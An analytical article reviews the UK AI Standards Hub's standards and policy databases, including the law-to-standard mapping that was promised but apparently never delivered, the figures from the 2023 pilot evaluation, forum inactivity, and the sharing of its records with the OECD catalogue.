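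Users of the AI Standards Hub's *Policy database* page could filter documents by jurisdiction, type of publication, topic, domain and application. The research library and the standards database also had the last three filters, so someone interested in explainability could search for that topic in each library and compare the results. Users could suggest missing items through a form on the Hub's *AI governance* page.

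### The promised mapping to laws

In its 2022 launch post, the AI Standards Hub promised to connect the libraries more closely through an "upcoming feature" that would map individual standards to the relevant legislation or regulatory requirements. This would have let a company start from a legal duty, such as managing the risks of a high-risk system, and find the standards that help with it. A search by topic can't do this, because a law and a standard may both be about transparency but require different things.

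The Hub does not appear to have delivered the mapping. In May 2026 the standards database had no filter for laws. The policy library's page has no filter for standards, and the ISO/IEC 42001 entry doesn't name any legislation. The legal status field was no substitute for the mapping because it didn't show which requirements a standard covers.

A guest post on the Hub's own blog also suggests that the mapping didn't exist. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith wrote that people had needed access to committee meetings, or had to piece together minutes and draft work programmes, to get a clear picture of the standards for the EU's AI Act. Some sources wrongly put the number of these standards as high as 40. Smith chairs the AIQI Consortium, an AI quality group in which NPL, BSI and UKAS also take part. To clear up the confusion, Smith had built a separate free website that shows each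 standard's status, target date and relation to the Act's requirements. The post would probably have mentioned it if the Hub already had such a tool.

*Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the requirements of the EU AI Act. It found that international standards partly covered the requirements and that planned European standards would address many of the remaining gaps. BSI's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* page describes a proposed technical report on how the harmonised standards relate to the Act and to one another.

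The Hub doesn't seem to have explained what happened to its own version. Such a mapping takes legal judgement as well as data entry, and someone has to revise it whenever a law or standard changes. That would have been hard to commit to while funding was uncertain.

### What the pilot evaluation found

Most of what is known about how people used the database comes from the evaluation of the pilot, which Taylor and colleagues wrote for the consultancy Oxford Information Labs in July 2023.

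The consultancy had four main sources for its evaluation. DSIT surveyed users between 15 February and 15 March 2023 and got 29 responses, equal to 3.34% of the 869 accounts. DSIT also interviewed 16 people. The consultancy sent its own questionnaire to DSIT and the three partners, and read the monitoring reports that the partners had written for DSIT. The evaluation was independent, but DSIT, which had funded the Hub, collected the evidence from users, and the partners supplied much of the rest.

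In six months the website had about 15,100 visitors. The Hub notified its community of ten changes in the status of standards and recommended commenting on four drafts open for consultation. Users clicked through to the drafts on BSI's site 793 times.

The 793 clicks are probably the best evidence that the observatory worked as intended, because they show people going from the Hub to a draft they could still influence. But one person can click several times, and the evaluation doesn't cover how many of these visits led to a comment or whether any comment changed a draft. BSI could have roughly estimated how many comments came through the Hub by asking commenters how they had heard about the draft.

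Ten status changes also seem few for a catalogue of 346 standards. Few of the standards may have changed stage during those months, or the Hub may have announced only the changes it thought important. The evaluation doesn't make clear whether the ten include automatic notifications to followers.

Users liked the filters and stage tracking, but survey respondents ranked community and collaboration as the most important of the Hub's four pillars, ahead of the observatory. Respondents from the private sector were most interested in training. Respondents may still have valued the database, since someone could find the right standard there quickly but get more from meeting the people who write it.

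Taylor and colleagues warned readers to treat the percentages with caution, because a few answers could change them a lot and disengaged users were less likely to respond. The warning is easy to miss in the government's summary of the AI Standards Hub evaluation, which reports that "nearly 70%" of respondents agreed the Hub was helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards. That was 17 out of 25 people, counting any score of 6 or more out of 10 as agreement. The summary also reports that 82.4% saw the Hub as a good place to collaborate. At most 29 people answered, so that figure must be 14 out of 17, and one different answer would have changed it by about six percentage points.

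The survey also asked people whether they could easily identify relevant standards through the Hub. The partners had built the database to make this easier, but the evaluation doesn't report the answers.

Interviewees said the Hub encouraged them to get involved with standards bodies, though most recognised that they couldn't yet judge its effect on the adoption of standards. The partners wanted to measure their impact more directly, for example by the increase in UK participation in standards development. The evaluators recommended a set of indicators with targets, which could use the pilot's figures as a baseline.

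The Hub doesn't appear to have published comparable usage figures since then. In a project description for the 2025 AI Action Summit, it presented the database as a way to track key AI standards but didn't say how many people used it.

### Followers and replies

The listings are some later evidence, because they show how many replies and followers each entry has. The ten entries on the AI Standards Hub page from May 2026 had no replies or followers, but the Hub had updated them only a month earlier and some may have been new.

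A copy of the AI Standards Hub listing from 17 November 2025 is slightly stronger evidence. Its 13 entries had not been updated for seven months and had no replies or followers. The counters seem to have been working, at least in the policy library, where the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation had five followers.

These 23 entries are less than 5% of the database, and many cover narrow subjects. Few people were likely to follow a document on quantum key distribution networks, for example, though ISO/IEC 42001 may have had many followers. If nobody followed an entry, even a prompt update triggered no notifications.

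The forum was probably silent partly because the Hub spread a small community over many pages. Each standard had its own discussion on the AI Standards Hub forum, which opened with the same automatic invitation. At the end of the pilot there were only about 2.5 accounts per standard. The community activities that users ranked so highly were probably the live ones, since the Hub's 13 events during the pilot drew 801 live attendees in total.

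### The OECD's copy of the records

From 2024 the Hub's records also reached people who didn't use its site. In *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, Khullar announced that the Hub would supply records to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. The OECD published its version of the announcement on 9 September (Khullar, 2024).

The Hub shared only published, AI-focused standards with the OECD's catalogue of tools, leaving out drafts and AI-enabling standards. This suits the catalogue's users, who want something they can apply now. But drafts are more useful for following AI standardisation, because the chance to comment on a standard has passed by the time it appears in the catalogue.

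The OECD's record for IEEE 7001 includes the standard's long scope statement, credits the AI Standards Hub and links to the Hub's database for more information and community features. People who have used the standard can also describe their experience there, but none had done so. The Hub's site has closed, so the link may no longer be useful, but the OECD's copy keeps some of the Hub's descriptions available.

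It may also have kept some of their mistakes, including the draft wording for ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2026 an OECD analyst added that standard to a separate OECD database of AI policies. That record, OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), refers to organisations that "develop, provide or use" AI systems, as the published standard does. The OECD therefore had two descriptions of the standard, and its analyst's was closer to the final text.

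### Measuring trends

Following a single standard and measuring a trend require different things from a catalogue. A company that wants to comment on a draft needs that draft's entry to be accurate and up to date. A researcher who wants to know whether the number of sector-specific standards is growing faster than the number of general ones needs counts of both at several dates, all based on the same definition of an AI standard.

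The Hub doesn't appear to have published any such series or a downloadable file of its records. Its listing pages had filters but no visible export option. The total was also of little help, since the pages from November 2025 and May 2026 both give it as "more than 500".

A researcher could have built a time series by copying the listings at regular intervals, but an increase in entries might only mean that the Hub had added older standards. If staff added a 2021 standard in 2025, it would look like growth in 2025. Counting by publication date would avoid this for published standards but leave out drafts, which give the earliest sign of where the field is heading.

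Some publication dates in the research library are probably the dates on which the Hub added or edited the records. On one of the AI Standards Hub's *Research and analysis* pages, three of the ten items are dated 11 October 2022, the day before the Hub launched, and two others are dated 8 January 2026. A chart based on these dates would show a false burst of research just before the launch.

No published study or gap analysis seems to have taken its data from the database. The Joint Research Centre, for example, started instead from the standards that the European committee was considering.
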